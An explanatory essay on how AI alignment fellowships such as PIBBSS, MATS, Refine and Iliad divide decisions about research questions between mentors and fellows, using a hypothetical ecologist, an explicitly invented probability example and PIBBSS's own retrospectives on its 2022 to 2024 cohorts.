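# Mentor direction and research freedom in cross-disciplinary AI alignment fellowships

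## Who chooses the question in a cross-disciplinary alignment fellowship

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend, and to keep them doing so as they grow more capable. In its funding call for *The Alignment Project*, the British government asks how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Many researchers work on *prosaic alignment*, the alignment of AI systems built with current machine-learning methods. They train a language model, probe it, and try to change its behaviour. Others work on *agent foundations*, the theory of what agents, goals and optimisation are, and rely more on proofs and philosophical argument than on experiments.

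The case for bringing ecologists, neuroscientists and economists into alignment research is that they have spent their careers studying systems that adapt, compete and pursue goals. Alignment researchers constantly borrow from these fields because they have to reason partly about machines that nobody has built yet, but few have had time to learn the fields properly. Since 2022, a fellowship called PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has paid people from such fields to work on alignment. The organisation behind it now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. By PIBBSS's count, its first 20 fellows included about five philosophers, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, three biologists, two economists and a chemist. A fellow's *home field* is the discipline they trained in before entering alignment.

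A fellowship of this kind funds about three months of full-time research. For its Cape Town cohort, from November 2026 to February 2027, PIBBSS offers about 20 researchers $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. Each fellow gets a mentor, a desk in a shared office, talks by visiting researchers, retreats at the start and end, and a symposium to present their work. MATS, a much larger fellowship built on apprenticeship to established alignment researchers, pays more. According to its call for applications, the 12-week program starting in January 2027 provides $6,400 a month and, on the technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing.

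Three months is a short time, especially for a fellow who must first learn a second field, so it matters a great deal who picks the research question and when. In a *mentor-led design*, an alignment researcher proposes or must approve the fellow's question. In a *fellow-led design*, the fellow chooses the question, usually from the home field, and others only advise. No alignment program has compared the two under controlled conditions.

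### One ecologist, two designs

A hypothetical fellow is an ecologist who wrote her doctorate on shallow lakes. Such lakes can flip from clear to murky, and she knows the statistical signs that sometimes precede the change. As a lake nears its tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so successive measurements become more strongly correlated and their variance increases. She writes her own simulations but has never trained a neural network.

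Suppose she joins a mentor-led program. Her mentor wants to know whether advanced AI will take the form of a few general-purpose agents or a crowd of specialised services, and has noticed something in ecology that might bear on it. Energy-rich ecosystems such as rainforests hold many species, a lot of them with fairly simple ways of feeding. Energy-poor ecosystems hold fewer species, and several of those are more versatile at finding food. Does the pattern also hold in deserts, in the mountains and in the sea? If it does, do ecologists' models of energy flow tell us anything about a world in which computing power is cheap? (This question is real. The PIBBSS organisers offered it as a sample project in 2022 and credited the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit with the idea.)

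She did not come to the fellowship to work on this question, and it has little to do with lakes. But she knows from the first morning who wants the answer and why, and most of the reading is ecology, which she reads fast. Much of her value is in checking the idea. If the rainforest pattern only reflects which animals biologists like to study, she is the one in the pair who will notice, and a sensible mentor will let her drop or rebuild the project.

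If she chose the question herself, she would ask whether her lake statistics also give warning before a neural network abruptly changes its behaviour during training. If they do, a developer might get notice of a new ability or unwanted behaviour before it appears. Her first weeks would be quite different from those on the energy project. She would need someone to teach her how to train a small network and save copies of it along the way. She would also have to find out whether machine-learning researchers have already tried the idea under another name, and find someone in alignment to whom the answer would matter.

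The ecologist also has to work out where the analogy fails. A lake sits near an equilibrium and drifts back to it after a storm. A network in training does not settle in this way, because the training procedure keeps changing it, so it is not clear what "recovery" would mean. This work is *epistemic translation*, which means carrying a concept or result from one field to another while checking where the analogy fails. Nora Ammann, one of the first PIBBSS organisers, brought the idea to the fellowship. The energy project needs translation too, but there the mentor has made the first guess and the ecologist tests it. With the lakes, she makes the guess herself, and somebody who knows neural networks is best placed to test it.

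### Four decisions

In real programs, the choice between mentored and free research involves four separate decisions: who proposes the question, who can veto it, who supplies skills the fellow lacks, and who judges the result. Different people can fill these roles, so a fellow can have a mentor and still choose the question.

MATS's *Autumn 2026* program page shows nearly the whole range of ways to decide who proposes a project. MATS divides its fellows into streams, each with its own rule and one or more mentors who have a research agenda. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks write that they "will assign the project direction", though fellows get a lot of freedom in how to pursue it. In two biosecurity streams, fellows get a short list of projects. In the stream run by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, mentors pitch projects and fellows may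 pitch their own, then everyone has about a week to try things out before projects are assigned. In the theory track, the mentors of a stream on how neural networks represent the world want fellows "taking the lead on a relevant project of their choice".

The power to veto a research question can matter more than who proposes it. Another biosecurity mentor at MATS gives fellows "wide latitude" over the project, including ideas the mentor has not thought of, but "subject to my agreement", to make sure that the path is useful and viable. Under the definition above, that design is mentor-led even if every idea in the project came from the fellow. When a fellow has no mentor, the organisers can still hold a veto. Nora and Dusan, who ran the PIBBSS fellowship in 2023, let a handful of fellows pursue their own research without a mentor, but only where they were excited about the proposed direction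 and had enough evidence that the fellow could work alone.

Missing skills are a more practical matter, and for the ecologist perhaps the decisive one. MATS welcomes technical researchers without machine-learning experience, but on the empirical track MATS treats the ability to design and run experiments on language models or similar systems as essential. Research managers at MATS, who are staff separate from the mentors, meet most fellows weekly and help when a project stalls. Mentors vary: the one who offers wide latitude also warns that "I will not debug code". PIBBSS has had trouble here too, and in PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on 2024 the organisers still listed more technical support for experimental work among the things to improve. (A *retrospective* is a program's published account of how one of its cohorts went, written by its organisers.)

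This decision also affects which question a fellow chooses. The ecologist can do the energy project with the skills she has, but she can't do the lake project unless someone helps her train a network. A program that lets fellows choose freely but offers no such help in effect steers them towards theory, even though nobody vetoes their choices.

A *generalist mentor* is an adviser who offers criticism on any research direction and does not recruit fellows to the adviser's own agenda. Two programs, Refine and AFFINE, had no topic-setting mentors, and PIBBSS has moved some way in that direction. In 2022, alignment researchers rather than fellows proposed the PIBBSS projects. In its 2025 call, PIBBSS described the mentor as someone who helps fellows navigate the risks from AI and apply their own knowledge to them.

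MATS and PIBBSS differ in who judges fellows' work. At the end of the main program, MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS bases its decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of work the fellow submitted during the program, so people other than the mentor have a say. PIBBSS has no comparable review. Its fellows present at a symposium, and the assessments in its retrospectives come from organisers and mentors.

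### How programs divide the decisions in 2026

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, offered to mentor fellows in the summer 2026 PIBBSS program on her own learning-theoretic agenda, a highly mathematical line of work in agent foundations. She determines nearly everything about the question, while fellows contribute technique from their home field. They choose from a list of projects she provides. In a typical project, the fellow explains an existing idea from the agenda in more detail or with more rigour, sometimes adding a few basic proofs. Applicants must already have proved original theorems.

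Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs a three-month fellowship that grew out of a joint residency with PIBBSS. Its *Announcing* post for summer 2026 describes individual, mentored research. The autumn listing, *Iliad Fellowships in Applied Mathematics for AI Safety* (Ogar, 2026), adds that projects depend on the fellow's research background, that fellows may work within an existing direction or develop a new one, and that they are meant to produce a research proposal. Iliad's *Announcing* post for the autumn says that fellows may drop in on lectures from the Intensive, a separate Iliad course of about a month. It also says that Iliad selects applicants on estimated mathematical strength, so the ecologist would struggle to get in unless her lake models rest on serious mathematics.

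| Program | Proposes the question | Can veto it | Supplies missing skills | Judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS, winter 2026–27 | Applicant, with the program's help, during interviews | Organisers, through selection | Mentor, talks, other fellows | No formal examiner; audience at a symposium |
| Kosoy's stream in PIBBSS, summer 2026 | Kosoy, by a list from which fellows pick | Kosoy | Her reading list and lectures; fellows bring the mathematics | Kosoy; readers of the published write-up |
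| MATS, 2026 | Mentor, fellow or both, depending on the stream | Usually the mentor | Mentor and research managers; empirical fellows bring machine learning | Mentor and double-blind reviewers, for the extension |
| Iliad Fellowship, autumn 2026 | Fellow and mentor, from the fellow's background | Presumably the mentor | Mentor; lectures of the Intensive | Presumably the mentor, then whoever might fund the proposal |

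Kosoy's fellows were in quite different positions from the other PIBBSS fellows that summer, though they belonged to the same program. Readers can therefore infer little about a program's design from its name, and almost nothing in the case of MATS.

The programs also settle the research question at different times. PIBBSS fellows do most of the negotiating before they arrive. They can apply without a project, then develop a proposal and find a mentor over several rounds of interviews. This saves working time but makes a mentor's veto hard to see from outside, since an applicant whose question interests no mentor may simply not get an offer. Many MATS fellows negotiate after they arrive. One theory mentor aims to settle the topic by the second week, and another MATS mentor has fellows try several problems and expects them to focus almost entirely on one by the third. Choosing a question this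 way takes about a fifth of a ten-week program, although fellows presumably learn something from the problems they drop.

### Relevance, novelty and satisfaction

The designs can be compared on three measures. *Relevance* is how closely a result relates to a problem that matters for making AI systems safe. *Novelty* is how much a question, method or result differs from what alignment researchers were already pursuing. *Satisfaction* is how content fellows and mentors say they are with the program, usually in a survey at the end.

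Rating a project's relevance requires a view of where the danger lies, and alignment researchers disagree about that. Kosoy thinks her agenda is the last good chance of solving the technical problem, and values other agendas mostly to the extent that they combine with it. The ecologist's lake statistics are worth very little by that standard. An engineer who watches training runs at an AI company might rate the same result highly, even while agreeing with Kosoy on every fact about the project.

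How novel an idea seems depends on what the judge has read. Slow recovery before a tipping point is familiar to ecologists and may be new to an alignment researcher, but a physicist who studies how networks learn might recognise it as something colleagues have already tried. A typical project from Kosoy's list would score low on novelty even if it went perfectly, because it aims to make an existing idea clear and rigorous.

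Relevance ratings are a particular problem in mentor-led fellowships because mentors often rate the answers to questions they picked for seeming relevant. Part of a high rating therefore reflects the mentor's earlier judgment of the question rather than the fellow's work. Fellows who choose their own questions can be biased towards their projects in the same way, and an outside judge may undervalue an answer to a question that nobody in alignment was asking. Double-blind review prevents favouritism towards a person, but reviewers still bring their own opinions about which problems matter. A relevance or novelty score therefore means little without knowing who gave it and whether that person also chose the question.

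Satisfaction is simpler in this respect, because fellows know best whether they were content. But it doesn't show whether their research was useful. The ecologist might love her three months studying the lakes and produce nothing an alignment researcher can use, or find the energy project dull but give her mentor the answer he or she needed.

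## The arguments for mentor direction and for research freedom

PIBBSS began as a mentor-led program. For the first fellowship, in the summer of 2022, Nora Ammann and her co-organiser TJ had alignment researchers propose the projects and then looked for fellows with the expertise to work on them.

### Why PIBBSS gave alignment researchers the choice

Ammann and TJ started from the fact that nobody could experiment on machines that did not exist yet. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum faces the same problem in his book about what animals on other planets might be like. He has no aliens to study, so he reasons from natural selection. He argues that it constrains what an animal does more tightly than what it looks like, which lets him say more about how aliens would behave than about their appearance. Ammann and TJ hoped that alignment researchers could reason in the same way from brains, ecosystems,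 languages and institutions.

Some alignment researchers already worked like this. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had used human evolution to think about training. Evolution selects for organisms that pass on their genes, yet the humans it produced want many other things. Training that selects networks for good scores might likewise produce one that pursues something else.

This kind of borrowing takes a lot of knowledge. In *nora's shortform*, a set of forum notes, Ammann separates *domain scanning*, which means searching other fields for ideas or methods that bear on a given problem, from *epistemic translation*, which comes afterwards. The translator has to understand the other field's body of knowledge, work out which parts matter for the problem, and put those parts in a form, often mathematical, that people working on the problem can use. A computer scientist may know that philosophers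 have argued about justice for centuries and still be unable to use their work until somebody writes a notion of justice down formally.

The translator therefore needs to know both fields in detail, and few people do. The organisers named one exception, Steven Byrnes, who had more or less taught himself neuroscience for his alignment research. Most neuroscientists had no reason to learn alignment. A fellowship could pair an alignment researcher with a neuroscientist for twelve weeks.

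That still leaves open which of the two should pick the topic. The organisers wanted the choice to come from someone who knew what the answer would be used for, and they called this letting demand drive supply. Their reason was that shallow analogies are hard to recognise. They had in mind cases like the forecasts that use facts about biology to estimate when advanced AI will arrive, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment theorist, had attacked at length. A shallow analogy looks much like a deep one at first, and it can take weeks of work to tell them apart, so someone has to choose a topic before the evidence is in. As a rough measure of an analogy's value, the organisers asked whether some alignment researcher was excited enough to spend time mentoring a project on it.

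The ecologist's energy project was one of their samples, and its layout shows how the scheme was meant to work. The proposal has three questions. The first two are about ecosystems and ecologists' models, and she could answer them without having read anything about AI. Only the third is about what those models imply for AI. The project's relevance depends entirely on that question, which an ecologist would have been unlikely to think of. The order also lets her and her mentor stop early, having lost a few weeks, if the pattern turns out not to hold in deserts or in the sea.

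Another sample project starts from evolutionary biology. Living things are surprisingly robust to damage, and biologists have two explanations. Robust forms may be so common among all possible forms that even a random search would find them. Or selection may favour robustness, because mutations and changes in the environment keep harming fragile forms. The project is to find out how biologists tell these explanations apart, and whether the answer could help in designing training methods that find AI models which are robust and *corrigible* (they accept correction). If the first explanation carried over to neural networks, ordinary training might find robust models without much help, whereas under the second, developers would have to deliberately disturb the models during training.

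The organisers credited this second idea to TJ, one of the two of them, so "demand" in 2022 meant the judgment of a fairly small circle. The argument gives a good reason for an alignment researcher to judge early whether each idea would produce a useful answer, but a weaker reason for that researcher to come up with the idea. An ecologist could propose the lake project, and the organisers could look for a mentor who was excited about it and still reject it if they found none.

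Ammann's own notes contain a reason to distrust the market she and TJ set up. Writing about academic research in general, she points out that researchers play safe by working on topics their community already finds interesting, and that those interests partly reflect the community's history rather than the merit of the topics. She adds that markets fail when people can't easily specify what they want. An alignment researcher who has never heard of slow recovery before a tipping point can't ask for an expert on it. If demand drives supply, alignment never gets the ideas that nobody in the field knows to ask for, and those are arguably the ones most worth paying an ecologist for.

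### What newcomers inherit from their mentors

Adam Shimi took a related worry much further in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), which explained the thinking behind Refine, the program he ran at the AI company Conjecture. He was concerned with conceptual research, which proposes solutions or clarifies basic notions rather than running experiments. He thought none of the existing approaches would yield a full solution, although many might be "productive mistakes" that others could build on. He also read the history of science as showing that hard discoveries tend to come from many partial views of a problem, each of which reveals some of the evidence. For both reasons, he wanted far more people working on alignment from far more directions.

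Shimi blamed the lack of variety largely on mentorship. Almost every route into conceptual alignment research depended on the people already doing it, and newcomers absorbed their mentors' *ontological commitments*, or beliefs about what kinds of things make up the problem. A newcomer who picks these up while learning the field may never notice that they are beliefs. On the energy project, the ecologist accepts from the first day that it matters whether AI arrives as general agents or as specialised services. She can scrutinise the rainforest material closely without ever asking whether that distinction is a sensible way to divide up the future of AI.

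Shimi complained that newcomers who started on their own could get hardly any feedback, and that without it they lost motivation or drifted away from the core of the problem. His remedy was generalist mentors, who can see the value and the flaws in almost any approach. This also avoided taking up the time of the few established conceptual researchers.

Refine put this into a three-month schedule. The five participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how anyone can come to know things about alignment. For the other ten weeks, each of them was to generate an idea, discuss it with Shimi, and then either develop it or write it up and move on. The discussions covered each idea's assumptions, what was interesting about it and where it failed. Shimi was the only generalist mentor in the first cohort.

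A generalist still has a lot of influence under this scheme. Participants could drop an idea after discussion because it was not relevant, and Shimi openly wanted his feedback to keep "biasing the work towards the hard problem", which requires a view of what the hard problem is. Five established researchers, including Byrnes, Kosoy and Hubinger, had also agreed to read work by at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. Refine therefore tested work at the end by whether it excited alignment researchers, the criterion PIBBSS used to choose projects at the start. Refine's participants did have more freedom before that test, but anyone hoping for a grant or a job afterwards would have had a reason to think about those readers from the first week.

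It's also unclear how far Shimi's argument applies to a cross-disciplinary fellow. His main target was MATS, then called SERI MATS, which he described as an accelerated PhD in somebody else's research agenda. He was much friendlier to PIBBSS, which he saw as a program for diversification and whose fellows he thought might make good recruits for later Refine cohorts. A person who comes to alignment straight from university has few other ways of seeing the problem, so they tend to adopt their mentor's. The ecologist has spent years thinking in terms of feedbacks and energy budgets and will not lose the habit in a summer. She is unlikely to defer to her mentor on the ecological side of the analogy, but she knows little about AI and will probably believe what her mentor tells her about it.

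### Ignoring experts and deferring to them

MATS staff responded to this kind of criticism in 2023 by describing two opposite ways a training program can fail. In the first, newcomers never learn what experienced researchers know, and the field fills up with naive, overconfident opinions. Such a program explores as widely as possible, but its novices may keep making the same basic mistakes, making their originality less useful than it looks. In the second, newcomers absorb their mentors' views and defer to them, and everyone stops examining the assumptions.

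MATS treated the first failure as the more basic one. It generally did not accept scholars (its word for fellows at the time) without a mentor, and it tried to select people who were good at absorbing a mentor's understanding of the field. It then added measures against deference. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), Ryan Kidd, a director of MATS, lists several of these measures and writes that staff tell scholars to "download but don't defer". A month into the in-person phase, each scholar had to submit a plan explaining what danger the project addressed and how the work was supposed to reduce it. Seminars included speakers who disagreed with one another, and MATS tried to mix scholars from different streams in its housing and discussion groups. Several scholars switched mentors when their interests diverged.

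The research plan is probably the most useful of these, because it requires scholars to argue for a question that someone else may have chosen. But most of the measures apply only after a scholar has joined a mentor's stream, when much has already been decided. Scholars also have an obvious motive to defer to their mentors, because the current program considers the mentor's endorsement when deciding who gets a funded extension.

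One reader of Kidd's post thought that MATS worried too much about deference. This reader argued that inexperienced people who learn mainly from each other are a large source of bad ideas, and that if the field is making any progress at all, newcomers should expect to learn from those who made it. That's a fair point. Deference is useful to the extent that the mentors are right, and this is where the two sides disagree. Shimi expected all the current approaches to fall short, so he saw less to lose by skipping the apprenticeship.

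### Connectors and the time they need

Kidd later conceded much of Shimi's description. In 2024 he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS through Manifund, a grant-making platform, and explained why in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. He wrote that MATS selects scholars "to fit established mentors' preferences" rather than for their original research ideas. Its curriculum mostly builds scientific and engineering skills, with less emphasis on developing research questions or transferring knowledge between disciplines. He considered this a reasonable strategy for his own program but wanted another program to do what MATS did not.

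Selection of this kind limits freedom even where nobody assigns a project. In the MATS stream that the AI Futures Project runs on forecasting and governance, for example, the mentors promise on their page only to "talk through project ideas" with each scholar, but they look for applicants who are already excited about forecasting and governance. An ecologist who was excited about lakes might not be selected. A PIBBSS mentor who replied to Kidd argued more generally that a program that takes the top tenth of applicants by competence is unlikely also to get the most varied tenth by intellectual background.

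Kidd thought MATS was failing to train people he calls *Connectors*. The term comes from MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), which Kidd and three colleagues based on 31 interviews with senior people in the field. A Connector links theory to current experiments and chooses research directions based on original ideas. An *Iterator* runs experiments quickly and learns from each one, often within someone else's agenda. An *Amplifier* has enough technical background to manage researchers and projects well.

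Connectors seem to be the kind of researcher a fellow-led program would naturally produce, and the interviews suggest they need a lot of freedom. They take a long time to produce anything and sharpen their ideas by arguing with many different people. Kidd and his colleagues warn that judging Connectors by short-term output is unfair to them, and also found them more prone than Iterators to anchoring, or holding on to the first view they form. If so, the first mentor matters more for a Connector than for other fellows.

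A short fellow-led program might begin a Connector's training, but it can hardly complete it. Kidd put the ideal training period at 12 to 24 months. In 2024, MATS lasted 10 weeks, with an optional four-month extension. A PIBBSS fellowship lasts three months. MATS's program and its longest extension now total about 15 months, so a MATS fellow with a patient mentor may get closer to Kidd's ideal than a PIBBSS fellow with complete freedom over the research question.

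There was also little demand for Connectors in 2024. Small organisations usually form around one Connector's vision and want other people to carry it out. Funders of independent researchers told the interviewers they would prefer more proposals in a few promising directions to many speculative new ones. When asked about hiring another person with big ideas, one interviewee said there were plenty around "who don't actually have very good ideas". MATS concluded that it should weight its intake towards Iterators.

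The interviews have a weakness as evidence of what the field needs, because they could not include the organisations that new Connectors would found. One reader remarked that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The interviews are still decent evidence of what happens to fellows afterwards. The ecologist who spends three months on her own question may well produce something original and then find that nobody is hiring for it.

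John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 for a follow-up, *AI safety talent needs in 2026*. They still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experimental work. (Teichman defines Connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, a stricter definition than the 2024 one.) The interviewees also said that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who performs well under close supervision. This is a particular problem for mentor-led programs, where either kind of person could produce a good result.

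Automation also changes what a fellow can attempt. The ecologist could now ask an AI agent to train the small networks her lake project needs, and would depend less on finding a colleague with time to teach her. But Teichman's interviewees found that experienced engineers got far more out of such tools than beginners, who tended to accept badly designed code without noticing, so she would still want somebody to look at the code.

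### An open letter to MATS

Roman Leventov, a software engineer who writes about alignment, objected to mentor direction on different grounds in *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023). He worried less about which views mentors pass on than about whether they pass on good judgment at all. University students mostly absorb how to choose and test a scientific question through years of contact with supervisors. Leventov doubted that this works well even in universities, since it depends so much on the supervisor, and he thought it had little chance of working in a program that lasts a few months.

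He considered this serious because independent alignment researchers need the skill more than most scientists do. Their field has no settled methods, and unlike teams in large AI companies, they usually can't correct themselves through constant experiment. He found almost nothing on the philosophy of science or research strategy in the previous cohort's seminar list, and asked for direct teaching instead.

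Leventov had dismissed courses in machine-learning engineering as a poor use of time for theorists. The first commenter to reply thought the letter was "just wrong" in several ways, and argued that engineering lets people run experiments quickly, which makes it harder to stay wrong. Another reader defended giving newcomers problems from an existing list, since people in the older sciences learn by spending years on toy problems that no serious researcher would bother with. This is perhaps the best practical argument for letting a mentor choose the problem, and it doesn't require the mentor's agenda to be correct. The argument is weaker for a fellow who already holds a doctorate, although the ecologist is still a beginner at training networks and might gain from a few weeks of assigned exercises.

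Kidd replied that MATS already ran workshops on research strategy, and that staff other than the mentors helped scholars with it individually. Leventov accepted that the program was doing most of what he wanted, and conceded that a researcher who joins a team with a clear agenda needs much less philosophy of science. Another comment suggested that he had written to the wrong people, since the organisers probably left such matters to the mentors. MATS partly confirmed this. It offered an optional general curriculum, but mentors had the final say on some things, including which research projects to offer.

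In a companion post, *For alignment we should simultaneously use multiple theories* (2023), Leventov quotes Shimi's call for far more approaches and rejects it. He argues that human values are too complicated for any single theory to capture, but that a few theories together could cover most of them. One might cover 90%, a second might bring the total to 95% and a third to 97%, though he says these percentages are fictitious. With several decent theories already in use, a brand-new one would add hardly anything. He would therefore put most of the effort into five to seven existing theories, or fewer, and would favour those that AI companies or influential researchers have already taken up.

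The argument depends on the existing theories having different blind spots. Leventov thinks it very unlikely that they all miss the same thing. But Shimi's worry about inherited commitments is a reason to think they might, since people who learned the field from one another could easily share an oversight. Neither offers much evidence on this. Kidd told Leventov that he saw some chance that the field would need radically new approaches.

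Leventov applied his cap of five to seven only to theories of how to align an AI with human values. He thought almost as much originality as possible would be good in other work that would help the arrival of advanced AI go well, such as detecting anomalies in AI systems, information security and governance. Many fellows from economics or political theory would do this other kind of work. The ecologist's lake project, a search for warning signs, is close to anomaly detection, so even a strong sceptic of new approaches might let her choose it.

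### An illustration with invented numbers

The case for direction is mostly about relevance, and the case for freedom is mostly about novelty. An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a program funds 20 projects and counts a project as a success only if its result is both relevant and new. In a mentor-led program, each project has a 0.8 probability of being relevant and, if relevant, a 0.1 probability of being new. In a fellow-led program, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5.

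A mentor-led project then succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so 20 of them produce 1.6 successes on average. A fellow-led project succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so 20 produce 2.0 on average. If the projects' outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.92²⁰ (about 81%) for the mentor-led program and 1 − 0.90²⁰ (about 88%) for the fellow-led one.

The fellow-led program has more expected successes here, even though four out of five of its projects are irrelevant. But the mentor-led program would have more if fewer than 16% of fellow-led projects were relevant, instead of 20%. It would have as many if one in eight of its own relevant projects were new, instead of one in ten. No organiser could estimate these rates well enough to rule out such small differences.

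The assumption of independence also affects the result. Suppose that all 20 mentor-led projects rest on a single framework, which has a probability of 0.8 of being right, and that the projects are relevant only if it is. The expected number of successes stays at 1.6, but the chance of at least one falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.90²⁰), or about 70%, because there is a one-in-five chance that the whole cohort fails together, which is the outcome Shimi worries about.

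A program can reduce that risk without giving fellows more freedom. Suppose it recruits mentors from four unrelated frameworks, each with the same 0.8 probability of being right, and gives each framework five projects. The chance of at least one success rises back to about 80%.

| Invented case, 20 projects | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow-led, independent projects | 2.0 | 88% |
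| Mentor-led, independent projects | 1.6 | 81% |
| Mentor-led, four frameworks | 1.6 | 80% |
| Mentor-led, one framework | 1.6 | 70% |

If organisers mainly fear that everybody will be wrong in the same way, they can reduce much of that risk by choosing mentors who disagree with each other. MATS describes its choice of mentors as a diverse portfolio of this sort. Their frameworks may still be related, since mentors who trained in the same small field may share assumptions that none of them has noticed.

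The definition of success favours the fellow-led program more than any of the probabilities do, because it gives no credit to results that are relevant but not new. On these numbers, the mentor-led program produces an average of 14.4 such results and the fellow-led program 2. If each is worth even 4% of a full success, the mentor-led program has the higher total value. An organiser who values careful work on known problems, as Kosoy clearly does when she asks fellows to make existing ideas more rigorous, would need numbers much more favourable to the fellow-led program to prefer it. Someone who agrees with Shimi that all the known approaches will fall short might value such work at close to zero.

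Nobody has measured any of these inputs for an alignment fellowship. To estimate how often projects are relevant or new, a program would need judges who had no part in choosing the questions, and it would have to count failed projects as well as the ones it publicizes. The probability that a framework is right is harder to estimate, because each framework gives only one result, which may take years to arrive. The value of a relevant but familiar result depends partly on what one expects from existing approaches, so it can't be determined by counting past projects.

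## Organisers' reports from a mentored program: PIBBSS, 2022 to 2024

The PIBBSS organisers wrote a retrospective on each of the first three cohorts and estimated how many of their fellows made progress. In the first retrospective, they also sorted the projects by the kind of alignment research each addressed. They were judging their own program and had no other program to compare it with, but they were fairly frank about where biologists, physicists and philosophers made progress in alignment and where they got stuck.

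### The first cohort

The 2022 fellowship lasted 12 weeks and had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. Besides the philosophers, neuroscientists and biologists, PIBBSS counted about four fellows from physics, biophysics or complex systems, and one computational social scientist. Fellows could prepare beforehand in a six-week reading group on the risks from AI. During the fellowship they could work from a shared office in Prague or elsewhere, and the organisers held two retreats.

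The organisers estimated that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows "made interesting progress on promising research programs". They also thought 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment, and that the fellowship had made a real difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about the subject beforehand. Three to five long-term collaborations came out of that summer.

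Progress by 30% to 50% of the cohort seems respectable for people who had three months and were new to the field. But the organisers did not define "interesting", and they published no list of projects. When a reader asked why they had not linked to the work, they answered that much of it was not public yet. Some fellows had sent manuscripts to academic venues, and others wanted to develop their projects further first. Some projects had mainly informed the mentor's own research and might never lead to a publication.

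That last case makes a mentor-led program hard to measure, because a project can succeed without any visible output. Suppose the ecologist convinces her mentor in August that the rainforest pattern is an illusion. The mentor drops a bad idea and moves on to something else, which is a good outcome, but anyone counting papers would record a failure.

### Which projects gained momentum

The 2022 breakdown by target area comes closest to a comparison within one program. All the fellows had the same organisers and much the same support over the same summer, but they aimed to contribute to different parts of alignment.

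| Target area | Fellows | Projects | Subject | Organisers' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | about 5 | 4 | What agency, optimisation and cognition are | Among the most consistent; mostly indirect effect on safety |
| Alignment of complex systems | about 4 | 3 | Adaptive behaviour in systems of many kinds and sizes | Among the most consistent; mostly indirect effect on safety |
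| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | about 2 | 2 | How minds work, and the moral status of digital ones | Among the most consistent; mostly indirect effect on safety |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | about 5 | 5 | Training, interpretability, deception, learning human values | More direct effect on safety; results varied more and excited mentors less |
| Socio-technical ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 | Effects of AI on knowledge and society | No success rate given |
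| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 | Experiments and engineering on machine-learning systems | No success rate given |

The first three areas made up about half of the projects. PIBBSS judged that roughly half of those had gained research momentum, and attributed this largely to shared vocabulary. Decision theorists, cognitive scientists and people who study complex systems already ask many of the same questions as agent-foundations researchers, in similar words, so a philosopher who has written about rational choice can follow a paper on how an ideal agent should make decisions. The organisers nudged these fellows towards the questions in their home fields that mattered for alignment, an influence they describe as "gentle selection pressure".

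The weakness of these projects was their distance from any actual AI system. A better theory of goals might help someone predict what an AI will do, specify what it should do, or know what to look for inside it, but each of these requires further research by other people. The organisers accepted that this limited the projects' value.

Projects on the foundations of prosaic alignment had the opposite problem. They addressed the methods that AI companies use, and the organisers thought the area was very likely critical. Fellows tried to bring in ideas from evolutionary biology, cognitive science and statistical mechanics (the physics of how the behaviour of large systems arises from their many small parts). Some projects went well, but results varied more than in the theoretical areas, and mentors were noticeably less excited about them afterwards. The organisers wrote that the experience had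 changed their view of how hard it is to carry insights from one field to another.

The organisers' main example was evolution. To apply a result about natural selection to a neural network, a biologist has to decide what corresponds to the organism. Selection acts on a population whose members reproduce, whereas training usually adjusts a single network step by step. The organism could be the whole network or a circuit inside it that competes with other circuits. The two choices lead to different predictions, and biology has no rule for choosing between them. A fellow therefore has to work out the correspondence before using it, and the organisers thought existing accounts of it were not nearly detailed enough.

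The prosaic projects that gained momentum tended to have fellows who already knew machine learning. PIBBSS called the correlation strong and admitted that its teaching had not made up for a lack of background. For the next year, it planned to teach more about machine-learning algorithms and interpretability, and to give more weight to prior experience when choosing fellows for prosaic projects. There were only five such projects, so one different outcome could have changed the pattern considerably. The explanation is still plausible, because someone who has never trained a network will find it hard to say what in it corresponds to an organism.

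The organisers acknowledged that the ethics and experimental projects covered subjects many others were already studying. They valued the ethics projects for their philosophical grounding and the experimental ones for connecting theory with practice. They also noted that applied research can pass for safety work while mainly making AI systems more capable, but they thought the fellows on these projects were alert to the danger.

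### Relevance against tractability

The ecologist's energy project would have fallen on the complex systems side of this divide, and her lake project on the side of the foundations of prosaic alignment. Judging by the 2022 cohort, she would have a better chance with the energy project, and her ignorance of neural networks would count against her in the lake project. But if the lake statistics worked, a developer could use them on the next training run, while the energy project could at best improve someone's understanding of the future.

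In her case, the mentor proposed the easier, more remote question and she proposed the harder, more direct one. This is the reverse of the usual argument, which is that mentors keep projects relevant while fellows pursue whatever interests them. The 2022 breakdown is evidence only about the projects' target areas, not about who proposed them.

Fellows who chose freely might pick topics whose vocabulary they already knew, because they have only three months and want to finish. If most of a cohort did so, the program would lean towards theory without anybody having decided that it should. A mentor can counter this by proposing questions about current systems, but the fellow then needs knowledge that the proposal doesn't supply. Several projects seem to have run into trouble for this reason in 2022.

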